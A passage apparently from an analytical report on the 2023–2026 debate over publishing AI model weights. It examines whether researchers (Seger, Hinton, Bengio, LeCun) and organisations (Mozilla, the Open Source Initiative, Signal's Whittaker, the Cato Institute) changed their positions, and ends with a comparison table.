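Seger led the 2023 paper that argued for withholding some highly capable models. She has since moved to the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation. *Media Monitor* reports that in October 2026 MIT Technology Review cited her as saying that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good.

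This probably isn't a change of position, though it might look like one to someone who knew only the title of her 2023 paper. The safer alternatives that she and her colleagues proposed in 2023 do least for people who want independence from the developer, so a supporter of the paper could call independence the best argument for releasing weights and still consistently oppose release in some cases.

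GLM-5.3's hacking ability supports her premise that dangerous open models were coming, but the biology trials have left the size of that danger uncertain. A secondhand remark is not enough to show how she now weighs these results, or whether she would still draw the line where she did.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Evidence did change Hinton's and Bengio's minds, but about AI in general and before most of the argument over weights. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had once thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said. Bengio had come to a similar view the previous winter, after ChatGPT appeared. Both cited the progress of language models, which anyone could check, even if others interpreted it differently.

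Changing position was also somewhat inconvenient for both men. Hinton gave up his job, and both were casting doubt on a field they had helped create, although they also gained a great deal of public attention.

They changed position because of evidence that models were becoming more capable, but that is only one of the premises needed to argue against publishing weights. Neither man seems to have withdrawn his objection since. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, but many experts contributed to it, so it is a poor guide to his personal opinion.

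LeCun looked at the same progress and drew the opposite conclusion. He has long argued that language models are not the way to human-level intelligence, and if he is right, publishing them is much less risky than Hinton fears. Much of the disagreement between the three prize-winners is therefore empirical, and future models will provide evidence about it. But LeCun was also making a judgment about power. In October 2023 he wrote on X that, if campaigns about AI catastrophe succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". Bengio partly shares this judgment, since he too objected to letting one company decide.

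While LeCun worked for Meta, a sceptic could attribute his views to the company's strategy. He left at the end of 2025 to found his own company, a few months before Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Nobody seems to have reported that he changed his mind when Meta changed its policy. This is modest evidence that the opinion was his own, although a new company can also gain from free models.

### Campaigners for liberty and dispersed power

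**Mozilla** reached the same conclusion in July 2026, when it signed Nvidia's letter, as it had almost three years earlier, when it hosted the joint statement on openness, although its allies in 2026 included many more large companies. Most of Mozilla's income comes from a deal that makes Google the default search engine in Firefox, and Google keeps its best models closed. Mozilla was therefore arguing against its main customer's commercial preference, at least until Google signed the letter as well.

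The Open Source Initiative criticised Meta's use of the term "open source" in 2023, when Meta was the most powerful supporter of open weights. That is a good sign that it applies its definition even to its allies. By 2026 it had new figures to cite, and its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points to growing adoption, lower costs and a narrowing performance gap. These figures show demand for open models but don't measure the harm they cause, and a narrower gap could even be a reason for more caution.

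Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, wants to disperse power over AI but doubts that open weights do so. In an interview the AI Now Institute (2026) published in February, she said that the virtues of open-source software "do not cleanly map on to AI". She called the assumption that they do "narrative arbitrage", meaning that AI companies borrow the good reputation of open software. She made much the same case in a 2023 paper with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West.

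Her argument matters for anyone who supports open weights as a way to disperse power, because it concerns whether they actually do so, which is a factual question. Economists could look at whether good open models shift profits, customers and decisions away from the largest firms, or mainly create demand for those firms' chips and cloud services. If they mainly create demand, a supporter could turn against open weights without changing any value or learning anything new about the risk of hacking.

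In its 2026 article, the Cato Institute argued from liberty, but accepted that closed models are sometimes preferable for security and that there may be valid questions about using Chinese models in certain infrastructure. It also wanted policy not to favour either type of model too strongly. That principle would seem to rule out a law forcing companies to publish weights, which a campaigner who merely wanted open models to win could support.

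Cato's article wrongly attributes the July attack on Hugging Face to Anthropic's Claude, when OpenAI's models carried it out. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because Cato objects to government control, not to one company's product. The article also cites a January 2026 study in which open models reached more than 90% of closed models' performance. Cato counts this as wider access to useful tools, but someone worried about misuse could cite the same figure as a warning.

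Cato wrote that security was not the greater risk "right now", which leaves room for it to change position if the danger grows. It did not say how large the danger would have to be. Most campaigners on both sides have the same gap in their arguments.

### The changes compared

Companies changed position more than campaigners did, but they also had more occasions to. A developer has to make a public decision about weights every time it finishes a model, while a campaigner can hold a general principle for years without facing a particular release. Artzi thinks interests largely drive the debate, an explanation that fits Meta better than Hinton or Whittaker, who have no models to sell.

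The table sorts the parties by what they have said and done in public. It leaves out OpenAI because OpenAI's history resembles Meta's. "Neither changed" means no change is visible, since a person may have had private doubts. The last column covers only costs that outsiders can see.

| Result | Party | Did evidence prompt a change? | Action against own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion changed | Meta | Partly, by its own account: it cited safety in 2025 and April 2026, and its own tests in October 2026 | None clear |
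| Reasons changed, conclusion kept | Anthropic | No: it put authoritarian states ahead of misuse | Opposed a ban on rivals' models, limited access to Mythos Preview |
| Reasons changed, conclusion kept | Z.AI | Yes for the two-week delay, but it still published | A short delay, at small cost |
| Neither changed | Seger | No change visible, though she now stresses concentrated power | Nothing to sell |
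| Neither changed | Hinton and Bengio | Not on weights: AI's progress had changed their view of the danger by 2023 | Hinton left Google |
| Neither changed | LeCun | No | Unclear |
| Neither changed | Mozilla | No | Opposed the preference of Google, its main source of income |
| Neither changed | Open Source Initiative | No: it added figures on adoption | Criticised Meta, an ally |
| Neither changed | Whittaker | No | None clear |
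| Neither changed | Cato Institute | No earlier statement to compare | None clear |
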